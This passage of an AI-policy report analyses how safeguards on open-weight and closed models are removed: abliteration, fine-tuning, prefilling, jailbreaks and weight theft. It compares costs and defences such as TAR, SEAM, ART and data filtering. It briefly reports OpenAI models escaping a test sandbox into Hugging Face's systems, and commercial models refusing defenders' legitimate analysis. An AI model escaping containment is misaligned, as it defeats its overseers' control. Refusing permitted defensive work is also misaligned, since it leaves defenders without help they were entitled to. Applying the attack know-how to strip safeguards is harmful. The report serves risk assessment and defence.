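*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper and colleagues, notes that researchers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but even the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Part of this gap may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other, since 300 steps with 16 examples in each batch would cover 4,800 examples.

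The estimate is also rough. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the limit at a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Either number adds little to the attacker's expenses, since Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### A cheaper attack on the same defences

TAR and SEAM both assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested both defences against abliteration, which edits the weights without any training. They used Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after abliteration on two standard tests.

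| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 7% → 97% | 13% → 85% |
| SEAM | 1% → 93% | 2% → 73% |
| TAR | 29% → 33% | 5% → 26% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration on HarmBench. Its trap depends on gradients, which abliteration doesn't use. The edited model scored 61.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 63.0% before the edit, so abliteration didn't trigger the collapse that SEAM is supposed to cause.

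These success rates assume an attacker who tries 96 versions of the edit and counts a request as answered if any version works. Ten versions chosen in advance on a separate set of requests still achieved about 85% of the full success rate on average.

TAR appears to have done much better, but the 33% attack success rate reported for it on HarmBench is probably too low. Another table in the study gives 77% for the same search through all 96 versions and 66% for 20 versions chosen at random, and the full search can't succeed less often than a sample of those versions. On BeaverTails, a further test with a different judge put abliteration's success rate against TAR at 83%, not 26%. TAR probably does make abliteration harder, but these figures don't establish by how much.

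TAR's effect on capability is clearer. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original. Guessing gets 25%, so the model had lost almost half of the knowledge the test measures. An attacker who wanted a capable assistant might do better with a smaller, undefended model.

### The cheapest attack sets the price

Kuo, Smith and Yadav propose a fix called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. During training, the developer computes the refusal direction in each layer and finds the layer where removing it most increases harmful answers. The developer makes that edit on a copy, then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy would be worse at producing harmful text. ART uses the same idea as TAR but simulates an edit instead of fine-tuning, and developers can add it to an existing defence.

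The researchers report that ART lowers the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by 10 to 20 percentage points. On the small Gemma 3 1B model, adding ART to SEAM cut abliteration's success rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%. ART alone cut the rate by more, from 93% to 49%, but the model went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them.

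The researchers tested fine-tuning and abliteration against the same set of defences on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the higher of the two success rates, since an attacker can choose either attack.

| Defence | Fine-tuning | Abliteration | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% | 77% |
| SEAM and ART | 74% | 78% | 78% |
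| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% | 67% |

ART alone cuts the success of abliteration by about a third but does nothing against fine-tuning, so the attacker switches to fine-tuning. TAR and ART together do best but still fail two times in three. SEAM does far worse against fine-tuning in these tests than in its designers' tests. The two sets of tests used different models, training data and judges, so the cause is unclear.

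The same reasoning applies to cost. If *c*(*a*, *M*) is what attack *a* costs against model *M*, including the data, skill and time it takes to get a useful result, the price of removing the model's safeguards is

*c*(*M*) = min { *c*(*a*, *M*) : *a* is a known attack }

In 2024, removing the safeguards from Llama 3 70B cost under $2.50 in computing by fine-tuning and under $5 by abliteration. A defence that made fine-tuning a thousand times more expensive but didn't affect abliteration would have raised the attacker's cost only from about $2.50 to about $5, because the attacker could switch to abliteration. Its designers could still truthfully report a thousandfold improvement against fine-tuning.

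Like any work factor, the minimum effort needed to remove these safeguards can fall when someone finds a new attack. A person who downloads a copy with the safeguards already removed doesn't need to make that effort.

### Removing the knowledge instead

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. If a model never learned that material, abliteration would stop it from refusing, but it would still lack the facts. Someone would have to supply them, and the model would have to learn them.

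*Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with about 7 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. The full filter works in two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a list related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data.
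2. A small language model reads the rest and removes those it judges to contain dangerous material.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. These included a lot of harmless science, but the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tests.

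The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, representation rerouting, quickly failed even under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which restored nothing in the filtered models.

The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think data is a bigger obstacle than computing power. They attacked their models with a ready-made collection of 24,453 documents from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. An attacker without such a collection might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, though nobody has measured how good the documents have to be.

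*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) supports this view with models trained on protein sequences instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the ability almost completely, though larger models needed more computation. Filtering is therefore a strong obstacle only if the attacker can't easily get the removed data.

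In another outside test, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the models from *Deep Ignorance* and cast doubt on how much of their resistance comes from missing knowledge. Two sets of weights can produce identical answers and still respond differently to fine-tuning. In one comparison, an adjustment that took little compute and left each model's answers unchanged erased or even reversed the filtered model's advantage. The result covers only certain runs with limited training, but it means slow recovery doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge is absent.

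Filtering may also work better in combination with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to predict such text badly, alternating this with ordinary training. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach a model falsehoods by mixing inaccurate biology documents into the training data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering.

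Developers have to plan for filtering early, because they can't add it to a finished model. They may discover that the filter was too weak only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still rate filtering among the most durable defences available. Their framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3. They also describe an alternative in which developers confine selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training and withhold those parts at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

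### Supplying the missing facts in a document

An attacker can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Adding representation rerouting made the models fail even with the summary, but an attack that both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries defeated every combination of defences.

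This may help the attacker less than it seems to. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model mainly adds speed and explanation. A long project also requires knowing which papers to look for and how to combine them. Human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and a model with the relevant training might likewise search better than a filtered one. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

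### Where filtering fits badly

The evidence for filtering is strongest for whole areas of science and weaker for narrow scientific topics. Filtering out toxic text has not made models reliably harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on precise facts. A model can pick up such behaviour from almost any text, whereas details of how a virus spreads appear in relatively few documents.

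Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps heavily with that needed to defend one, and much of it is ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to prevent a model from writing exploits might also make it a poor programmer, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The biology results are therefore little reassurance about models like GLM-5.3, whose most worrying skill is writing cyberattacks.

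## The ranking, and what a closed API prevents

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only defence tested so far that adds much to the resources needed to tamper with a model once someone has its weights. The attacks therefore differ most in whether they require the weights. The table shows what each attack required in the documented cases. Prices are what researchers paid at the time, and attacking today's largest models would cost more.

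| Attack | Access | Data | Computing power | Skill | Time | How long it lasts | Can the provider detect or patch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | An account | A few test questions | Little, usually tens to hundreds of dollars in fees | None to copy one, expert to invent one for a strong system | Minutes to copy, 10 minutes to over 7 hours to develop | Until the provider patches it | Yes, both |
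| Hostile system prompt or prefilled reply | An API account, or the weights | None | Same as normal use | Low to moderate | Not measured | One request at a time | Yes on an API, no on the attacker's machine |
| Fine-tuning through a service | An account with a fine-tuning service | From 10 examples | The provider's, for $0.20 (2023) to about $50 (2025) | Low for a known method | 1.5 to 4 hours (2025) | Until the provider blocks or retires the model | Yes, by checking the data, the model and its use |
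| Direct fine-tuning | The weights | One prompt to thousands of examples | Under $2.50 for 70 billion weights, perhaps $500 for a trillion | Knowing how to train a model | 5 to 45 minutes for Llama 3 | Permanent | No |
| Editing the weights | The weights | A few hundred instructions, no answers | Under $5 for 70 billion weights | Expert to invent, low with a free program | Under 90 minutes for one new model | Permanent | No |
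| Steering | Control of the software running the model | A few hundred instructions, no answers | Hardly more than normal use | Modifying a running model | Not measured | While the attacker keeps applying it | Only on the provider's own computers |
| Downloading a stripped model | A public download | None | Enough to run the model, or $20 a month for a hosted one | Low | As long as the download takes | Permanent | No, though the hosting site can delete the file |

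### Why the attacks don't form a single list

Let *r*ᵢ(*A*) be how much of resource *i* attack *A* needs, where the resources are access, data, computing power, skill and time. Attack *A* is clearly less demanding than attack *B* if

*r*ᵢ(*A*) ≤ *r*ᵢ(*B*) for every *i*

and *A* needs strictly less of at least one resource. This rule ranks some pairs of attacks and leaves others unranked, because each attack in the pair needs more of something. Mathematicians call the result a partial order.

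Downloading a stripped model is clearly easier than making one. The download requires no data, training or knowledge of how models work, and running the model takes the same hardware either way. Copying a jailbreak that still works is also easier than inventing one.

Jailbreaks and tampering can't be ranked against each other in this way. A jailbreak needs only an account, but against the best-defended systems it can require more skill than any other attack in the table. In FAR.AI's test, an experienced red-teamer's combinations of known techniques all failed against the two strongest systems. Tampering needs the weights and little else, because a free program can do the editing.

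Fine-tuning and editing are also hard to rank against each other. Editing doesn't require the attacker to collect harmful answers, but this saves little work, since Che and colleagues used only 16 or 64 examples to fine-tune refusal-trained versions of Llama 3 8B on harmful material. Computing costs differ by a couple of dollars, too little to affect an attacker's choice.

The access column is unusual because the difficulty of getting access depends on the target model. An attacker can download Llama's weights but would have to steal Claude's. The same edit can therefore be one of the least demanding attacks on one model and one of the most demanding on another, so a usable ranking has to treat open and closed models separately.

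For an open-weight model, the attacks run roughly as follows, from least to most demanding:

1. Download a copy that someone else has stripped.
2. Change the system prompt or prefill the reply.
3. Edit the weights with an existing program, or fine-tune them.
4. Steer the activations, which means modifying the software that runs the model.
5. Use gradient search to find a jailbreak, which takes the most computation and often works less well.

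For a closed model:

1. Copy a jailbreak that still works.
2. Combine known jailbreak techniques or write a hostile system prompt, if the system is weakly defended, or use a fine-tuning service if the company sells one.
3. Invent a universal jailbreak for a well-defended system.
4. Steal the weights and then tamper with them.

Some of these positions are matters of judgement. For instance, prefilling comes before editing because it leaves the model unchanged, but it may need many tries per request, whereas an edited model answers on the first try. Someone with hundreds of requests might reasonably reverse the two.

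### When fine-tuning costs less than jailbreaking

The number of requests also matters when comparing computing power alone. At the usual six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes about

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 50,000 = 2.1 × 10¹⁵ operations

or 2,100 TFLOPs. Dividing this one-off cost by the cost per request that Ehghaghi and colleagues measured for jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B gives the point at which fine-tuning has paid for itself.

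| Jailbreak | TFLOPs per request | Requests needed to recover the cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 399.7 | About 5 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 38.9 | About 54 |
| Templates | 22.8 | About 92 |

Someone with a single question would save computation by using a template. Someone planning a long project would save it by fine-tuning.

The numbers depend on several assumptions. Each jailbreak figure is the average amount spent per request when half the requests have succeeded, so each successful request costs up to twice as much. If we count only successes and assume the fine-tuned model answers everything, fine-tuning could pay for itself after about 3 answers instead of 5, or 46 instead of 92.

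Other corrections favour jailbreaks. A fine-tuned model still needs about 3.5 TFLOPs to write each 250-token answer. Subtracting that from the 22.8 TFLOPs for templates raises the break-even point from 92 requests to 109. The jailbreak figures also include compute for the automated judge that scores each attempt, but an attacker could read the answers instead.

The largest uncertainty is whether the first fine-tuning run works. An attacker who tried 40 combinations of settings, as TamperBench did, would use 84,000 TFLOPs and would have to replace about 3,700 template requests to make up for that compute.

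The computation involved is too small to delay an attacker. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would finish the 2,100 TFLOPs in 21 seconds. Only someone with the weights has this choice, because nobody else can fine-tune the model directly. Gradient search also needs the weights, so an attacker who can run it could nearly always do better by fine-tuning.

### What a closed API rules out

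Direct fine-tuning, editing and steering all require either the weights or control of the software that runs the model. An API customer has neither, so a closed API blocks these attacks regardless of the customer's skill or computing power. Nor can anyone download a copy with the safeguards already removed, because the model isn't published.

This protects the model against customers, though not against employees who control the servers.

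### What it only makes harder

Jailbreaks and hostile system prompts still work through a closed API, but the provider sees every request and can filter it, patch the weakness or close the account. Account bans help less when an attacker can easily get another account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that this can be very easy. It describes commercial services that resell access to Claude and other leading models through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its customers' traffic to make abuse harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

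The UK AI Security Institute's automated search sent 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifiers. If an attacker spread that many queries evenly over 20,000 accounts, each account would send 33, and counting blocked requests per account might reveal nothing unusual.

There is no public evidence that anyone has run a jailbreak search this way. Anthropic also has other ways to connect accounts, and traced one campaign partly through identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Still, a ban hinders an organised attacker less than it hinders someone with one account and one credit card.

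### Features that reopen a blocked route

A provider can undo some of this protection by adding features, such as fine-tuning, prefilled replies or steering directions that customers supply themselves.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, includes fine-tuning and the reporting of token probabilities among the normal functions of a public API. One of the jailbreak methods that Che and colleagues tested uses those probabilities to search for a prompt, so an API that reports them makes the method available without the weights.

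A feature can also expose something the provider meant to hide. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction feature, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. The security firm Xint says the flaw let researchers move hidden reasoning from one model to another. This could make it cheaper to train a rival on OpenAI's models, though it didn't expose any weights.

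Providers can withdraw features that help attackers, as OpenAI is doing with fine-tuning and Anthropic has done with prefilling on its newer models. But honest customers lose those features too, so providers have a commercial reason to keep them.

### How secret the weights are

A closed API blocks tampering only as long as the weights stay secret. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from exploiting out-of-date software and using stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five levels of security by the attackers each one can probably stop.

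| Security level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Those groups' top-priority operations |

Besides the stolen weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and enough processors to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them. Computing for GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Judging by the largest open models, removing the refusals would probably add hundreds or thousands of dollars. Nearly all the cost of tampering with a closed model is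 therefore the cost of stealing it.

That cost is hard to estimate. One approach is to add up the market prices of the tools a thief would need, such as $500,000 for an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this overstates what a state would pay, because state hackers already have such tools and can reuse them.

The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat. Leading models take up terabytes, and one of RAND's measures for level 4 is hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system. Copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days at one megabyte per second, and over three years at ten kilobytes per second. A thief who can carry out a disk avoids the limit, which is one reason RAND also recommends keeping devices away from the machines that hold the weights.

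Companies don't publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on leaks and estimates. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, also puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. If these estimates are right, ordinary criminals would struggle to steal the weights, but a capable state might well succeed.

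Actual practice may be worse at some companies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, a specialist says that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. That would fall short of even level 2, which requires companies to store weights only on servers.

Level 5 is further away. Current best practice at the leading companies doesn't reach it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The first version of a proposed detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), appeared only in May 2026.

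Model weights have leaked before. RAND cites press reports that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and judges that at least one of them was among the best models at the time.

A more recent breach involved a model's use rather than its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The breach was serious because Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release. But a company can cut off access to a model on its own computers, which it can't do once someone has stolen the weights.

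The effect of a theft also depends on what the thief does next. A government that stole a model would probably keep it for its own use, which would leave most criminals no better off. If the weights leaked onto the internet, the model would in effect become open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware could tamper with it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without stealing anything from its servers. This is called distillation. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most providers forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

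In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The campaigns focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools.

American security agencies made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six Chinese companies and describes how they reached American models through official APIs, cloud companies, resellers and shared subscriptions. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another. The scale may have grown since February. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a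 second-hand summary, reports 151 million exchanges in a single campaign by Alibaba.

These accounts come from a competitor and a rival government, though they agree on the main points. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry as a whole.

Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A copy wouldn't inherit the classifiers, which are separate from the model, and the copy's developer could leave every refusal out of the training data. But the copy learns only from the original's answers, so unless the developer also had a jailbreak, the training data would contain little of the material that the original refuses to provide.

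How much this limits the danger depends on the subject. Detailed facts about a pathogen would have to come from somewhere else. Hacking relies much more on general programming and reasoning, which these campaigns targeted, so a copied model could get better at it without being trained on any forbidden answers.

Distillation on this scale is far beyond most attackers. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, training a model with 70 billion weights on all of them once would take about 6.7 billion TFLOPs, roughly three million times as much as the fine-tuning example above. The attacker would also need a capable model to start from and a team that knows how to train it. Like a jailbreak, distillation requires only customer access, but it takes much more data, computing power and skill. It gives the attacker a model that the provider can't switch off, though probably one weaker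 than the original.

Providers can detect distillation, but only by looking at many requests together. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A ban at that stage prevents further copying, but MiniMax would still have the answers it had already collected.

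### Switching to an open model

Most attackers have a much simpler alternative, which is to use another model. If *c*(*M*) is the cost of the least demanding attack on model *M*, the cost that matters for a given task is

min { *c*(*M*) : *M* is capable enough for the task }

A closed model's safeguards don't raise this minimum if an open model can do the same job, so they matter most for tasks that no open model can do yet.

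Someone refused by a commercial model can quickly switch to an open-weight one, as Hugging Face's staff did while investigating an attack. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The staff wanted AI to help analyse the attack, which meant showing it real attack commands and working exploits. According to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, the commercial models they tried first refused. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a month-old open-weight model, on their own hardware and got their answers.

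An attacker who meets the same refusals can also switch to an open-weight model, and no provider will have a record of the later requests. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the incident showed why open-weight models matter to defenders. The refusals delayed the defenders in the middle of an attack, but wouldn't have delayed an attacker who already had an open model running.

Switching from a closed model to an open one usually means accepting a less capable model. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated, based on outside data, that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. That is an average across general tests, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller. In one recent example that fits the shorter estimate, GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview and nearly matched it at building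 browser exploits.

The same gap is a rough estimate of how long a closed model's safeguards can keep a new ability out of reach. The Institute first saw models write workable laboratory protocols in late 2024. In a separate Institute study, people without a scientific background who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. If open models lagged by the usual amount, they could write workable laboratory protocols by about the summer of 2025, however well the closed models resisted jailbreaks.

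Not every attacker will switch from closed models to open ones. Renting enough hardware to run the largest open models costs money and leaves a record with the supplier. Someone with a working jailbreak for a leading chatbot gets a stronger model and needs only a laptop. A closed provider's defences therefore still affect attackers who can't afford the hardware or whose task is too hard for the open models they can run.

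## Deciding whether to release weights: gpt-oss and after

Attackers can switch to the best open-weight model available, so a developer that publishes a stronger one gives every attacker a new option. The best-documented decision of this kind is OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025.

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this tests only the published version, which attackers can change. OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing the weights.

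### An attacker with a million dollars

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine learning skills, access to specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. Removing refusals costs far less, but this attacker also wants to teach the model new skills. The researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That assumption depends more on the attacker lacking expertise than lacking money, since training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, or about $4.2 million at $2 an hour.

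The researchers first gave the model an extra round of training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without hurting its score on graduate-level science questions. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest behind human experts. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. OpenAI published neither version.

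### What the altered models could do

OpenAI compared the results with its High capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also compared them with results from its closed model o3, because it had already placed o3 below that threshold. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what someone might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. They also made comparisons with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

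The effect of removing refusals was clearest on a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. Both gpt-oss versions still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. The altered model was generally the best open model by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

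The cybersecurity training achieved little. The altered model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated company networks, every model failed every scenario unless it had hints. Removing refusals couldn't help because gpt-oss had never refused these tests. It failed for more general reasons, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that many on a live network would probably attract attention.

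OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in the model's initial training. This apparently had no effect, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI hadn't reduced this way. The strict filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked much better.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High capability even after this training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the release also wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered version. OpenAI published the weights under a licence that allows anyone to use and change them.

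### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It later explained that the fine-tuning took too many resources for outsiders to repeat. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. One rejected recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, when deciding whether a model is dangerous. The reviewer thought the test covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI thought dropping it would leave a major gap.

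A more serious objection from METR (2025) was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasoning. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, on these criteria, only partly addressed.

Without the missing criteria, outsiders can't tell how far gpt-oss was below the High threshold in biology, and the margin may have been narrow. METR notes that o3 was close to the threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so much depended on the test that one reviewer wanted to drop. A few weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology.

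METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

### Judging a model as though it had no safeguards

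OpenAI's approach suggests a general rule for open models. If removing the safeguards costs little, a developer should judge the model as though it had none, and then ask how much it adds to what attackers can already get. Let *D*(*M*) be the harm someone could do with model *M* after removing its safeguards and improving it within a realistic budget. The marginal risk of releasing *M* is then

*D*(*M*) − max { *D*(*M*′) : *M*′ is already available }

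The first half of the rule is well supported. Prefilling, abliteration and other methods can remove the safeguards in gpt-oss, and OpenAI's decision to release the weights never relied on those safeguards.

The second half is harder to apply because "available" depends on the attacker. Using o3 without refusals as the baseline assumes that attackers already have a jailbroken closed model. That is reasonable if a jailbreak takes ten minutes, but less so if it takes an expert seven hours and the provider may close the account. For anyone who can't manage that, the relevant comparison is the best open model. Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of an open release, even if the open model stays the same.

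Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs several. Far more people may be able to run one model than another with the same biology score. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for this. They also didn't maliciously fine-tune the other open models, so they probably underestimated them, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it should.

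### Many small steps

SecureBio had compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528 and generally found gpt-oss more capable. Then, while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, other companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in its own comparisons that both were competitive with the altered gpt-oss. These new models reduced the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss, even though gpt-oss was no less capable than before.

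The next developer can make the same argument and count gpt-oss among the models already available. If each release raises the best open model's score by at most *ε*, the score after *n* releases can be as high as

*S*₀ + *nε*

where *S*₀ is the starting score. Suppose the danger level is 20 points above today's best open model and each release adds four. Five releases are enough to reach it, and every developer along the way can truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about exactly this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

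The case for staying below an absolute limit weakens once any developer crosses it, and weakens further with each rival release. Staying below it still has some benefit, because a second dangerous model may be smaller, cheaper or easier to adapt than the first.

### Weights can't be recalled

A test before release measures what attackers can do with the methods available at the time, but the weights stay in circulation for years. Better training methods or better software for running AI agents could make the same weights more dangerous later. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets, and they say that restoring the filtered documents might have made the model more capable. METR adds that a biology start-up with a larger budget could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and publish the result, which others could then misuse. Its review did not cover this possibility.

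A developer can allow for this by leaving a margin between the altered model's ability and the limit. For gpt-oss, the margin was wide in cybersecurity, where the model couldn't complete any simulated network attack. The margin was narrower in biology, so releasing the weights was riskier there.

Irreversibility also gives waiting some value. A company can turn a closed model into an open one at any time, but not the reverse. If publishing brings benefits worth *b* per month, waiting *m* months is worthwhile when

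*m* × *b* < *p* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the wait reveals a serious danger in time to stop the release, and *L* is the harm avoided. Nobody can put reliable numbers on *p* or *L*. Still, the formula shows that waiting makes sense only if the developer uses the time to look for problems, since otherwise *p* is close to zero.

### What people gain from open weights

Publishing weights has substantial benefits. People can run an open model on their own computers, and the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. They don't have to send data to a provider, which matters to a hospital or a law firm, and the provider can't change or withdraw the model they depend on. OpenAI suggests that open models could be especially useful for health care in places where cost and privacy limit the alternatives.

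Safety researchers also benefit from open weights. Most knowledge of refusal directions, tampering and tamper resistance comes from experiments on open models, because outsiders can't do this work through an API. The UK AI Security Institute says some of its research requires access to weights. Defenders also sometimes need a model that won't refuse, as Hugging Face's staff found while investigating an attack on their systems.

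Price makes a large difference to competition. UK AISI's July 2026 evaluation, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. If every developer kept its weights private, customers would have much less choice, and a few companies would decide what everyone else could do with AI.

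Most of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A researcher studying refusals or a clinic summarising patient records may do well enough with a year-old model. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest for new models with abilities that no open model has yet, and weak for models without such abilities.

### Four to seven months

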